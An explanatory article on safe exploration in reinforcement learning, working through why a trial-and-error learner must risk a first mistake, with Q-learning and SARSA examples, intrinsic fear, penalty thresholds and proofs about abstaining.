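# Why online reinforcement learning must act unsafely to learn safety, and how learning from hypothetical situations addresses this

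## How reinforcement learning works and what counts as unsafe

A self-driving car that learned only from the results of its own actions would have to drive off a cliff to learn that it should not. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to explain a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. The problem matters a great deal for machines that work among people, though it hardly matters in a video game. The methods for avoiding it all give the program knowledge of the danger from a source other than its own accidents.

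### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

Suppose a program is learning to drive a car on a mountain road, with rock on one side and a drop on the other. The program is the agent, and its environment includes the road, the weather, the traffic and the car's engine and tyres. The state of the environment at each moment might consist of the car's position, heading and speed and the grip of the road surface. The agent picks an action, such as a steering angle or a pressure on the brake. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number, such as 1 point for every hundred metres the car covers. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy so that it collects more reward. An episode is a stretch of experience with a beginning and an end, such as one drive from the valley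 to the pass, after which the car goes back to the start. Together, the states, actions, rewards and chances of moving from one state to another are called a Markov decision process, or MDP.

If the next point were all that counted, the best policy would take every bend flat out. The usual objective therefore adds up the rewards of the whole episode. In the notation of Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a policy $\pi$ has the score

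$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, $H$ is the length of the episode, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over everything that chance may do.

The value of a state is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect from that state onwards if it keeps to its policy. Suppose the car earns one point for each step of a hundred metres, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. On a long open road, the car's state has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If a rockfall blocks the road two hundred metres ahead, the value is only 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, although the next step earns one point in both cases. Many learning methods estimate such values from experience, for states and for individual actions,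 and then favour the actions with higher estimates.

### Exploration

A reward scores only the action the agent took. Unlike a driving instructor, who tells a pupil what the right action would have been, it gives the agent no information about the alternatives. The agent therefore has to explore, which means taking actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn about them.

Suppose the road forks, with one branch going over a shoulder of the mountain and the other through a tunnel. The car starts with an estimated value of 0 for both, happens to take the shoulder road first, and collects 40 points. If it now always picks the branch with the higher estimate, it will compare 40 with 0 and take the shoulder road on every later drive, even if the tunnel is worth 70. Nothing can correct the estimate for the tunnel, because no experience of the tunnel ever comes in. A learner that never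 explores keeps its first habits. (The designers could start both estimates at 100 instead, and then a disappointing 40 on one branch would send the car to the other. That is exploration too, only arranged in advance.)

The simplest remedy is to have the agent act at random a small part of the time. At the fork, this loses a few points. Above the drop, it is dangerous, because a car that makes ten steering decisions a second, one in twenty of them at random, turns the wheel randomly every two seconds on average. Subtler ways to explore don't remove the conflict between exploring and staying safe. Ray, Achiam and Amodei observe in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents need to explore to learn good policies by trial and error, but that certain errors, such as a robot injuring a person, are unacceptable even during exploration.

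### Who collects the data, and what the agent builds from it

In online reinforcement learning, the agent learns while acting in the environment, from the data its actions produce. It drives with its current policy, uses the new data to update that policy, and then drives with the updated one. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and does not act until training is over. Someone or something else chose the recorded actions. *Learning from the Test* (2026) lists random exploration, hand-written rules, experts and previously trained agents as possible sources. For the mountain road, the recordings might be a year of trips by a local bus driver.

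Terms in the literature do not always match this distinction. "Off-policy" methods can learn from drives that some other policy made, but many of them also collect new ones. "Batch" reinforcement learning sometimes means offline learning and sometimes means methods that gather fresh data between rounds, so *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) avoids the word. The danger depends on whether the learner is out on the road. An agent that studies old drives and then makes new ones is learning online, at least once the new drives begin. Still, *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a policy learned offline is likely to be a safer starting point for further practice than a random one.

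Agents also differ in what they build from their data. A model-free learner goes straight from experience to a policy or value estimates. It may learn a low value for accelerating into the hairpin without predicting what the car would do next. A model-based learner has a model that predicts what follows from an action, and it uses those predictions to choose actions. A model learned from data, rather than from equations written by an engineer, is called a world model, dynamics model or learned simulator. The practical difference, according to Leike and Reddy (2019) in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, is that model-free methods learn through trial and error, while a model-based agent can use its model to anticipate the consequences of an action and so avoid unsafe states.

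Model-free agents and agents with a world model can both learn from drives they chose themselves or from the bus driver's. An agent with a world model can also try thousands of actions inside it while the car stays in the garage. But the accuracy of the model's predictions about the drop depends on its training data, and if that data comes only from the agent's own early drives, it includes no fall until the car has had one.

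### Unsafe states and three kinds of harm

An unsafe state is a situation the agent should never enter, in training or in use. Leike and Reddy give the examples of a mobile robot driving into a ditch and an agent writing an embarrassing email to one's boss. The email does no physical damage and no sensor would detect anything wrong, so a person has to recognise the problem. The safe exploration problem is how to learn good behaviour without entering unsafe states. In what Leike and Reddy call its hardest version, the agent starts with no information about how the environment works or where the unsafe states are.

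Many researchers use a more permissive definition, which attaches a safety cost to each step and requires the expected total not to exceed a threshold. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as maximising $J_r(\pi)$ subject to $J_g(\pi) \le b$, where $J_r$ is the expected reward, $J_g$ the expected safety cost and $b$ the threshold. If going over the edge has a safety cost of 1 and everything else has a safety cost of 0, a threshold of 0.001 permits a policy that goes over once in a thousand drives, and only a threshold of 0 requires that it never goes over.

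Mistakes also differ in whether they can be undone or made up for. If the car drifts onto the gravel, loses a few seconds and carries on, the error is recoverable because good driving later can make up for it. A worse accident ends the episode but allows a reset. In one of the simulated arenas that Rahtz and colleagues built, falling off the edge ended the episode at once, and the agent could begin another. A catastrophe is a mistake that nobody can undo or make up for later. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give the example of a self-driving car that crashes, since driving well afterwards can't compensate for the crash.

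Whether an agent can recover from a fall depends on its surroundings as much as on the fall itself. In a simulator, a reset takes a moment. If an empty car falls on a closed test track, resetting it takes a crane and money. If a passenger is aboard, no reset is possible. Plaut and colleagues observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that the agent can recover from any error, for instance because someone periodically returns it to the start. Under that assumption, an algorithm can try everything and still recover.

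The usual score is a sum of rewards, which makes it easy to miss what the assumption leaves out, because enough reward can offset any finite penalty. The conventional agent that Rahtz and colleagues trained for comparison received +1 for each apple it collected and −1 for falling off the edge, so one apple cancelled out one fall. That is fine for a simulated fall. For catastrophes, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the sum with a product. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances. If catastrophe is certain in any round, the whole product is 0. Small risks also accumulate. A car with a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each drive has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand drives.

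### Safety in training and safety in use

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines the goal of its field as achieving high reward while satisfying safety constraints "during training and deployment". A policy can satisfy the constraints in one of these phases and violate them in the other.

A car that learns online on the real mountain might go over the edge 200 times in its first 5,000 drives and never again. Tests of the finished policy would then show no falls, although 4 per cent of the training drives ended in one. A second car might learn offline from the bus driver's recordings, all made in summer. It has no accidents in training because it does not move, but on the first icy morning it brakes for the hairpin exactly where the bus driver braked in July, and slides off. This difference between the situations in the training data and those met in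 use is called distribution shift.

Research systems show the same split. According to Wachi and colleagues, online methods do not usually guarantee safety during learning and may take many unsafe actions before they settle, whereas offline methods run no risk in training but often yield policies that are either unsafe or overly conservative. Wachi and colleagues also tested policies that let the user set a limit on safety cost, and compared that limit with the cost the policies incurred. The policies exceeded the limit on some tasks and stayed needlessly far below it on others, and on some tasks they did either one depending on the limit. Excess caution counts as a failure because a car that never leaves the garage is safe in both training and use, but useless.

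The cliff problem arises from requiring an agent to be safe while it is still being trained. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a collection of test environments for learning under safety constraints, illustrates this aim with a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. Plaut and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that doing all the training in a laboratory where every error is recoverable doesn't solve the problem, because sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet unfamiliar situations once deployed. An agent that keeps learning after deployment is being trained while it is in use, so it has to be safe throughout.

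### Four kinds of hypothetical experience

To learn without having the accident, the agent has to learn from situations that are hypothetical, in the loose sense that they did not happen to it in the real environment. There are four rather different kinds of these situations.

In an engineered simulator, the car goes over the edge inside a program, and the people who wrote its rules supplied the knowledge that cars fall. Recorded experience is hypothetical only for the agent, because the near miss in the log actually happened to the bus driver. A world model produces imagined rollouts, which are sequences of actions and predicted results that are not carried out on the real road. What it can predict about the drop depends on its training data. A human judge can watch a video of a situation, or read a description of it, and say how bad it would be. In this case the knowledge comes from the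 person, and Rahtz and colleagues' one stated assumption is that a human can recognise when a sequence of events contains an unsafe state or is heading towards one.

Researchers often combine these sources. In the method that Leike and Reddy describe, a world model generates hypothetical behaviour, a person scores it, and a reward model learns to predict the person's scores. An agent acts in the environment only after these steps. The reward model is needed because a world model might predict the view through the windscreen of a car in mid-air in perfect detail without indicating that this view is worse than any other.

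## How a trial-and-error learner finds out about a cliff

In *Architects of Intelligence*, a 2018 book of interviews, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, points out that a person can learn to drive in 15 hours without crashing. He says a car using the reinforcement learning methods of the time would have to drive off cliffs 10,000 times before it learned. IEEE Spectrum's *AI and Psychology Researchers Debate the Future of Deep Learning* reports a variant with a tree instead of a cliff and 50,000 crashes instead of 10,000. The numbers are probably figures of speech. LeCun attributes the gap to people already having a sense of what would happen if they steered into the tree.

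*Avoiding Unsafe States in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, a 2022 paper by Rahtz, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind, takes up the example and makes the more modest claim that online reinforcement learning "must act unsafely in order to learn not to act unsafely". It doesn't say how often the car has to fall. LeCun objects that the car has to fall too many times, whereas the paper objects to its having to fall at all. A small calculation shows where the falls come from and which of them a better learner could avoid.

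### Two falls at one square

Q-learning is among the best-known model-free methods. In its simplest form, the learner keeps a table with one entry for every pair of a state and an action. The entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total reward the learner will collect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the best available actions after that. After every step, the learner corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

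Here $r$ is the reward for the step, $s'$ is the state that followed, and $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the table's highest entry for that state. The bracket is the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and the table's prediction. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference is added to the table. If the step ends the episode, $r$ alone replaces the first two terms in the bracket. This example uses a discount factor $\gamma$ of 1 to keep the numbers simple.

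Suppose we divide the mountain road into squares and put the car on one at the edge. If it moves forward, it falls, which gives a reward of −100 and ends the episode. Turning away from the edge is safe and worth −15, because the goal is 15 steps away and each step gives a reward of −1. The table already has the right value for the safe turn, but the car has never tried moving forward here, so that entry still has its starting value of 0. The learning rate is 0.1, and the learner is greedy, meaning it always takes the action with the highest estimate.

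| Visit | Estimate for "forward" | Estimate for the safe turn | What the car does | New estimate for "forward" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −15 | goes forward and falls | 0 + 0.1 × (−100 − 0) = −10 |
| 2 | −10 | −15 | goes forward and falls | −10 + 0.1 × (−100 + 10) = −19 |
| 3 | −19 | −15 | takes the safe turn | −19 |

The car falls twice. The first fall happens because 0 is more than −15, and the table has no way to mark the difference between an action that is harmless and an action that the car has never tried. The second happens because a learning rate of 0.1 takes in only a tenth of the bad news. (If the safe turn also starts at 0, the car still falls twice, but the second fall comes later, once the estimate for the safe turn has sunk below −10.)

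The number of falls depends on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.01, the car falls 17 times before the estimate drops below −15. At a rate of 1, it falls once, but such a learner discards everything it knew about an action each time it tries the action again, which is a problem when outcomes are random. No learning rate reduces the number of falls to zero, and impossibility theorems extend this result well beyond Q-learning.

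The table also doesn't generalise. If the road has ten edge squares, the car has to fall twice at each, 20 times in all. A state also includes heading and speed, so 50 positions along the edge, 10 headings and 10 speeds make 5,000 states, enough for LeCun's 10,000 falls. Most of those falls happen because the learner treats every state as new, and a learner that could apply what it learned at one bend to the next wouldn't need them. The first fall is harder to avoid. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) state in *Trial without Error* that, without prior knowledge, a model-free agent will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one.

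### What a better starting estimate is worth

Suppose instead that the entry for "forward" starts at −50. The safe turn is at −15, so the greedy car takes it on every visit and never falls. The −50 is inaccurate, since the true value is −100, but it only has to be below −15 for the car to choose the turn.

A starting estimate that prevents falls and does little other harm has to be low for driving forward at the edge and higher elsewhere, so whoever writes the table must already know where the edge is. Starting every entry at −50 doesn't require that knowledge, but it leaves "forward" and the safe turn tied on the first visit, and the car may well pick the wrong one. It also stops the car from finding out about good things, such as the tunnel at the fork in the road.

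In The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* (2018), Andrey Kurenkov makes a broader complaint about learners that start from nothing. He compares them to someone who learns an unfamiliar board game by playing thousands of games, knowing only which moves are legal, instead of asking for the rules. He also considers the standard defence that an agent without human preconceptions can surpass people, as AlphaGo Zero did at Go. That defence relies on losses being harmless, as they were for AlphaGo Zero, which could play millions of games.

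### Random actions and the cliff-walking grid

So far the car has been greedy. If it also explores by picking one of four actions at random on 10 per cent of its steps, it goes forward at the edge on 10 per cent × ¼ = 2.5 per cent of its visits, or 25 falls per thousand visits, however well it has learned. These falls no longer teach the car anything useful, because they push its estimate for "forward" from −19 down towards −100, and an estimate of −19 was already low enough for it to choose the safe turn when not exploring.

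A learner can, however, take its own missteps into account. The standard illustration is a small grid from the textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. Gymnasium, a library of test environments for reinforcement learning, includes an adaptation called *Cliff Walking*. The grid has 4 rows and 12 columns, with the start in the bottom left corner, the goal in the bottom right, and a cliff along the ten squares between them. The player loses 1 point for each ordinary step and 100 for stepping into the cliff, which also sends the player back to the start. The episode ends only when the player reaches the goal. The shortest route takes 13 steps, going up one square, along the edge of the cliff and down again.

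Q-learning finds this route. Its update uses the highest estimate in the next square, so the table describes how good each square would be for a player who makes no more random moves. The edge is safe for that player, but the actual player still moves randomly at times. With a 2.5 per cent chance of falling from each of the ten squares above the cliff, it has roughly a 22 per cent chance of falling during each crossing.

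SARSA is a close relative of Q-learning that changes one term:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Now $a'$ is the action the player takes next, including random ones. (SARSA is named after what its update uses: state, action, reward, state, action.) So when a random move takes the player over the cliff, the loss lowers the estimate for the step that brought it to the edge. The expected loss from falling while walking along the edge is about ten squares × 2.5 per cent × 100 points, or 25 points, while walking one row higher takes two extra steps. SARSA therefore learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid and collects more reward during training than Q-learning does, even though Q-learning has better estimates of the ideal route.

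SARSA is safer than Q-learning here without having any more outside information, but it learned to keep away from the edge by falling off it. Its advantage also depends on the random moves continuing. If the designers gradually reduce them to nothing, both methods end up on the edge route. That route is safe when every move goes where the player intended, but in Gymnasium's slippery version of the grid, some moves go in a different direction.

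### Why a network may fall again

Nothing changes an entry in a table except another visit to that square. A car that has learned about an edge square therefore keeps the lesson, even if it doesn't come back for a million steps. No table can hold every view through a windscreen, though, so practical systems replace it with a neural network that takes in the state and puts out an estimate for each action. A Q-learner of this type is a deep Q-network, or DQN. One set of weights produces all the estimates, and so a fall at one bend can lower the estimates at other bends that look like it. (This doesn't necessarily make the falls few: the conventional apple-collecting agent in DeepMind's simulated arena fell more than 900 times.)

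Shared weights also have a drawback, because training on the straight road can change the estimates at the cliff. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) explains how this leads to repeated accidents. A DQN usually trains on samples from a store of recent experience, the replay buffer. Early on, the buffer contains many falls, so the estimates near the edge are low and the policy learns to stay away. New experience then pushes the old falls out of the buffer. With no falls left to train on, the estimates at the edge can drift up until the policy goes back there. Keeping all past experience only slows this down. If a car has fallen 100 times in 10 million steps and the network trains on random batches of 32 steps, a fall turns up about once in 3,000 batches.

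Psychologists and computer scientists had known for decades that networks lose old knowledge when they train on new material, and called this catastrophic forgetting. Here, the agent forgets the danger because it has become good at avoiding it. Lipton and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians from time to time to retain what it learned about avoiding them.

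The toy problem *Adventure Seeker* shows the effect. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn, it moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus some random noise, and earns a reward equal to its position. If it moves past either end, it falls off and the episode ends. An excellent policy is simply to go right below a certain height and left above it. A deep Q-network (DQN) found a good policy quickly, but with further training it collapsed into always going right, because the reward keeps rising all the way to the drop. On Cart-Pole, the classic task of balancing a pole on a cart, the DQN settled into a constant rate of accidents.

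Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network to predict the probability $F(s)$ that a state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps. After each catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last few states before it into a danger buffer, and it puts the earlier states of the episode into a safe buffer. Half of every training batch for the fear network comes from each. The falls thus make up half of its diet however rare they have become, and the danger buffer never discards them. The fear network's output then lowers the target that the Q-network trains towards:

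$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

The fear factor $\lambda$ is the number of points subtracted for a catastrophe predicted with certainty. On *Adventure Seeker*, where a turn earns at most 1 point, Lipton and colleagues set it to 40, and every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. On Cart-Pole, a fear network that reacted only in the last five moves didn't help, because by then the pole could not be saved. The successful runs used milder warnings that began much earlier. Simply showing the Q-network more of its past catastrophes did not help.

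The results on three Atari games, with each lost life counted as a catastrophe, were less uniform. In Asteroids, the agents with fear scored higher and died less often. In Freeway, they learned quickly, while the plain DQN scored nothing. In Seaquest, they scored higher but died about as often as before, and Lipton and colleagues suspect that the game rewards trading lives for points.

Lipton and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the fear penalty lowers average reward only slightly. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in the danger zone with probability at most $\epsilon$, then an optimal policy for the penalised rewards loses at most $\lambda\epsilon$ in average reward, where $\lambda$ is the fear factor. With a fear factor of 0.5, as in the Atari games, and an $\epsilon$ of 1 per cent, the loss is at most 0.005. But on a mountain road, the best drive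 runs beside the drop nearly all the way, so $\epsilon$ could be close to 1 and the guarantee would be very weak.

Intrinsic fear also relies on the agent falling. Lipton and colleagues assume that something can recognise a catastrophe after it happens, and the method learns from catastrophes the agent has caused, so it can help prevent later falls but not the first.

Later work has mostly confirmed that forgetting is a problem but has not settled how to fix it. *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) describes an agent that still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of training steps, for what its designers thought was a related reason. They stored the starting situations of episodes that had gone badly and sent the agent back to them. It navigated more cautiously, but its average reward did not improve. *On Catastrophic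 Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020) found that learning about one part of a game can damage what a network has learned about another part of the same game, and that this was more common than researchers had thought. So a car could forget the cliff even if its task never changed. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes forgetting as a significant barrier for agents that learn one task after another.

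Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) object in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* that earlier methods require the agent to sample dangerous states, which can wreck a robot. Their agent instead gets its knowledge of a danger from whoever chooses its examples, much as a young animal picks up a fear from its parents. It stores a few short sequences of images that lead up to the danger, and an internal signal deters it whenever its own recent experience resembles them. In a simulated street scene where "death" ends the episode without any penalty, the agent learned to avoid it.

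### Why a larger penalty doesn't help

A larger penalty can reduce the number of falls, but it can't prevent the first fall at each edge square, because the penalty enters the table only through an update made after the car falls. With a penalty of −200 instead of −100, the first fall lowers the estimate for "forward" from 0 to −20, which is already below −15. The car then falls once at each of the ten edge squares instead of twice, reducing the total from 20 falls to ten. With a penalty of minus one million, it would still fall ten times.

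A large penalty doesn't prevent forgetting either, because it affects the network only while the training data includes falls. Saunders and colleagues tested this on Atari games where they defined certain events as catastrophes, such as letting the paddle in Pong go near the bottom of the screen. In Pong and Road Runner, they set the penalty above the most reward an agent could collect in a whole episode, so that no reward could make up for a catastrophe. The agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without any oversight, but the rate did not seem to be falling toward zero in either game. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced the continuing catastrophes to forgetting. They couldn't use such a penalty in their third game, Space Invaders, because the version of DQN they ran there clips every reward to +1 or −1.

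The size of the penalty does matter for what the agent learns in the end. Put the goal 150 steps away instead of 15, and the safe turn is worth −150. A fall at −100 is now the better deal, and Q-learning will correctly learn to drive off the cliff. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, work out how large the penalty must be to rule this out. They consider tasks that end when the agent reaches either a safe goal or an unsafe state, and their threshold is

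$$\bar{R}_{\min} = \min\left\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\right\}$$

where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest ordinary rewards and $D$ is the longest the task can take on average, under any policy that does finish. $C$ measures how much the agent's choices affect whether it ends up safe, from 0 for not at all to 1 when nothing is left to chance. If the reward for entering an unsafe state is below this threshold, every optimal policy makes the chance of ending there as small as possible. With rewards between −1 and 0, a longest task of 150 steps and no chance involved, the threshold is −150. If $C$ is only 0.5, it is −300.

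Setting an enormous penalty would avoid the calculation, but it slows learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues ran Q-learning on a grid with a lava square, where a quarter of the agent's moves went astray, and tried penalties from 0 to −5. Learning took longer with the larger penalties. One possible reason is that a large penalty makes an estimate slow to recover from bad luck. Suppose the estimate for the safe turn is −15, and a rare gust blows the car over the edge as it takes that turn. With a penalty of 100 and a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate drops to −23.5, and six uneventful turns bring it back to within 5 points of −15. With a penalty of 10,000, it drops to about −1,014. Recovery then takes 51 uneventful turns, and the low estimate discourages the car from returning to the square where it would make them.

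Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the agent calculate the penalty from the highest and lowest values it has estimated so far, so the designers don't have to guess it. When outcomes depend partly on chance, the agent raises the penalty a little each time it enters an unsafe state.

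## Why the first mistake cannot be avoided without outside knowledge

A learner more sophisticated than Q-learning would fall off the cliff less often, but it still couldn't be sure of avoiding the first fall. It would lack the necessary information, which neither a better algorithm nor more computing power can provide.

### Four premises

The argument for this has four premises:

1. The agent gets information only about the actions it takes.
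2. Before the agent tries them, dangerous and harmless actions look alike to it.
3. The agent has to find out which actions are good.
4. Its mistakes happen in the real world.

Such an agent can't recognise a dangerous action in advance, can't learn about it from anyone else and must eventually try it. When it does, the harm is real. The argument depends on all four premises, and each is false for some agents.

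Some learners can find out how actions they didn't take would have turned out. A weather forecaster who predicts rain finds out the next day how a prediction of sunshine would have scored, because her forecasts don't affect the weather. Marcus Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, calls an environment passive if the agent's output doesn't influence it, and expects that a single general-purpose learner can do well in all such environments. The mountain road is not passive, and the car receives a reward only for the action it took.

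A car that starts with no knowledge can see that a cliff looks different from a road, but the entrance to a tunnel looks different too, and the car has no reason to expect a low reward from one and a high reward from the other. Generalising from experience could help it avoid the cliff. A car that has slid down a small bank might expect worse from a larger one. This works where small, survivable versions of the danger exist and the agent is right to assume that similar situations have similar results.

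Why should the agent have to find out what is good, if it already has something that works? The car could drive the shoulder road for 40 points every day and never learn that the tunnel is worth 70. It would be safe, and it would also be a poor learner. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the choice between using what one knows and trying something new a longstanding and fundamental problem of the field. Many methods settle it by favouring the unknown. The upper confidence bound rule, for instance, picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

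$$Q(a) + \sqrt{\frac{-\ln k}{2N(a)}}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the expected reward of the action, $N(a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken it, and $k$ is a constant. With $k$ = 0.05, the second term is a bonus of 1.22 after one trial and 0.12 after a hundred. Before the first trial, $N(a)$ is zero and the bonus is infinite, so the agent takes every action at least once. That is a good way to find the tunnel, and a very bad way to behave at the edge.

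The premise that mistakes happen in the real world is probably the easiest to make false, since engineers can often have the car make them in a practice environment instead. But someone has to know enough about cliffs to build that environment.

### Heaven or Hell

Hutter's paper also contains an example, now called the Heaven or Hell problem, that turns the argument into a proof. In a version for the car, the road forks in thick fog. In one possible world, the left branch leads to a good road, where the car earns a point at every step from then on, and the right branch leads over a drop, after which the car never earns anything again. In the other possible world, the branches are swapped. The car chooses once, and everything it has observed before then is the same in both worlds.

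Let $p$ be the probability that the car goes left. Since the car's observations are identical in both worlds, $p$ must be the same in both. Over $T$ steps, the car earns an expected $pT$ points in the world where left is good and $(1-p)T$ points in the world where right is good. These sum to $T$, so in at least one world the car earns, on average, no more than half of what the best policy would. With $T$ = 1,000 and $p$ = 0.9, its expected regret, meaning the reward it loses compared with the best policy, is 100 points in one world and 900 in the other. Always going left loses nothing in one world and all 1,000 points in the other, while tossing a coin limits the worst-case expected loss to 500.

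The result is the same whether the car gets $p$ from a table of numbers or a planner with unlimited computing power, because the fog hides any information the planner could use. Plaut and colleagues make the general point that an agent can't neglect an unexplored action, because it could lead to paradise, but can't risk it either, because it could lead to disaster.

Half of the coin-tossing cars in this example take the good branch. They learn where the drop is without falling, because only two worlds are possible and a good road on one side means a drop on the other. A lucky agent can therefore learn about a danger without having the accident, but no agent can be guaranteed to do well in both worlds. The claim that an online learner "must" act unsafely applies to a learner that has to be ready for every possible environment, and doesn't mean that every car will fall.

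An agent can still solve a problem with unavoidable mistakes if it can recover from them. At the foggy fork it can't, because a single error ruins everything that comes after it. In another of Hutter's examples, exactly one of $N$ possible outputs is correct, and the agent can find it only by trying one after another. Whatever order it chooses, the correct output may come last, after $N-1$ errors. Similarly, someone with a thousand keys and one lock may have to try 999 wrong keys, but loses only time.

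### When the agent may decline to act

The car in the fog has to take one of the branches, but many real machines can stop and do nothing. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, work out how much that option helps. In each round of their model, the agent receives an input, a list of $n$ numbers describing the situation, and chooses between two actions. It can abstain, which always gives a reward of 0, or commit, which means following a policy it already has. Committing can earn at most 1 point but can lose any number of points.

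The existing policy works well in familiar conditions, which are represented by the origin, where all $n$ numbers are zero. The distance $\|x\|$ from the origin measures how unfamiliar an input $x$ is. Committing at the origin gives a positive reward. Elsewhere the reward for committing may differ, but it changes by at most $L$ points per unit of distance (a Lipschitz condition). The agent sees this reward, with some random noise added, only when it commits. Abstaining is safe, but the agent then learns nothing about the reward it would have received by committing.

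Liaw and Plaut first prove that an agent of this kind needs to be cautious. Standard algorithms often begin by trying every action once, whatever the input, and this can make their expected regret infinite. If an input's distance $\|x\|$ from the origin is 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛, and so on, each possibility adds 1 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. If the reward for committing is $1 - L\|x\|$, an agent that commits blindly in the first round loses at least $L\|x\| - 1$ points compared with abstaining, so its expected regret is infinite too. The loss in any particular run is finite, but the average is infinite because the possible losses grow as fast as their probabilities shrink.

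The same proof covers agents that commit blindly with some fixed probability, and agents that abstain for a fixed number of rounds before committing, since they learn nothing about committing while they wait. But it depends on extremely unfamiliar inputs appearing fairly often. If no input were ever more than 50 units from the origin, a blind commitment would lose less than $50L$ points, which may be terrible but is finite.

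A second theorem shows that caution can't always protect the agent. In one example, $L$ = 1, the run lasts $T$ = 100 rounds, and every input lies 100 units from the origin. Committing yields a reward of 1 everywhere in a good world, but $1 - \|x\|$ in a bad world, which is −99 at this distance. In both worlds, the reward is 1 at the origin and changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, so the agent's assumptions allow both. A fair coin flip determines which world the agent is in.

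Until the agent commits for the first time, nothing it observes depends on the world, so it behaves the same way in both. Let $q$ be the probability that it commits at some point during the 100 rounds. If it does, there is an even chance that its first commitment takes place in the bad world and costs 99 points compared with abstaining, so its regret averages at least 49.5. If it never commits, there is an even chance that it was in the good world and missed 1 point in each of the 100 rounds, so its regret averages 50. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

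$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \ge 49.5\,q + 50\,(1-q) \ge 49.5.$$

(The printed proof multiplies by the smaller of the two probabilities at this step. For an agent that is certain to commit, the smaller probability is zero and the bound disappears. Weighting each case by its own probability repairs the proof.)

Without noise, the agent can achieve exactly 49.5 by committing in the first round and using what it learns to act correctly afterwards. This is the average of two outcomes, no loss and a loss of 99 points. The safe alternative, abstaining throughout, gives up about as many points on average and never more than 100. With longer runs and inputs that lie correspondingly farther out, the bound is $(T-1)/2$, or roughly half a point per round however long the agent has to learn. Theorists usually want regret to be sublinear, meaning that the loss per round shrinks towards zero as the run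 gets longer, but no algorithm can guarantee that here.

The two theorems do not rule out an agent that explores only near the origin. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm always abstains if the input lies outside a ball of radius $\ln T$ around the origin. It divides the ball into small cubes and tracks the average reward it has received in each. It commits in a cube until the average is so low that committing there is bad even after a generous allowance for noise and for variation within the cube. After that, it always abstains in that cube. The agent still makes mistakes, but with $L$ = 1 and $T$ = 100, the radius is about 4.6, so it can lose around 5 points on a single commitment but never 99.

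If the inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut bound the algorithm's expected regret by the sum of two terms. The first covers rounds in which the agent abstains because the input is too unfamiliar, and equals $T$ times the share of inputs at least $\ln T$ from the origin. The second covers mistakes on inputs closer to the origin. It grows like $T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}$, multiplied by a logarithmic factor and a constant that depends on $L$ and the noise. The sum is sublinear for every fixed $n$, but the exponent in the second term approaches 1 as $n$ grows. Over a million rounds, the power of $T$ alone is 10,000 for one dimension, about 316,000 for ten and about 873,000 for a hundred. An agent that always abstained would lose at most a million. In a hundred dimensions, the guarantee is therefore hardly better than that of always abstaining, and the logarithmic factor makes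 it worse. A camera image has many more than a hundred dimensions.

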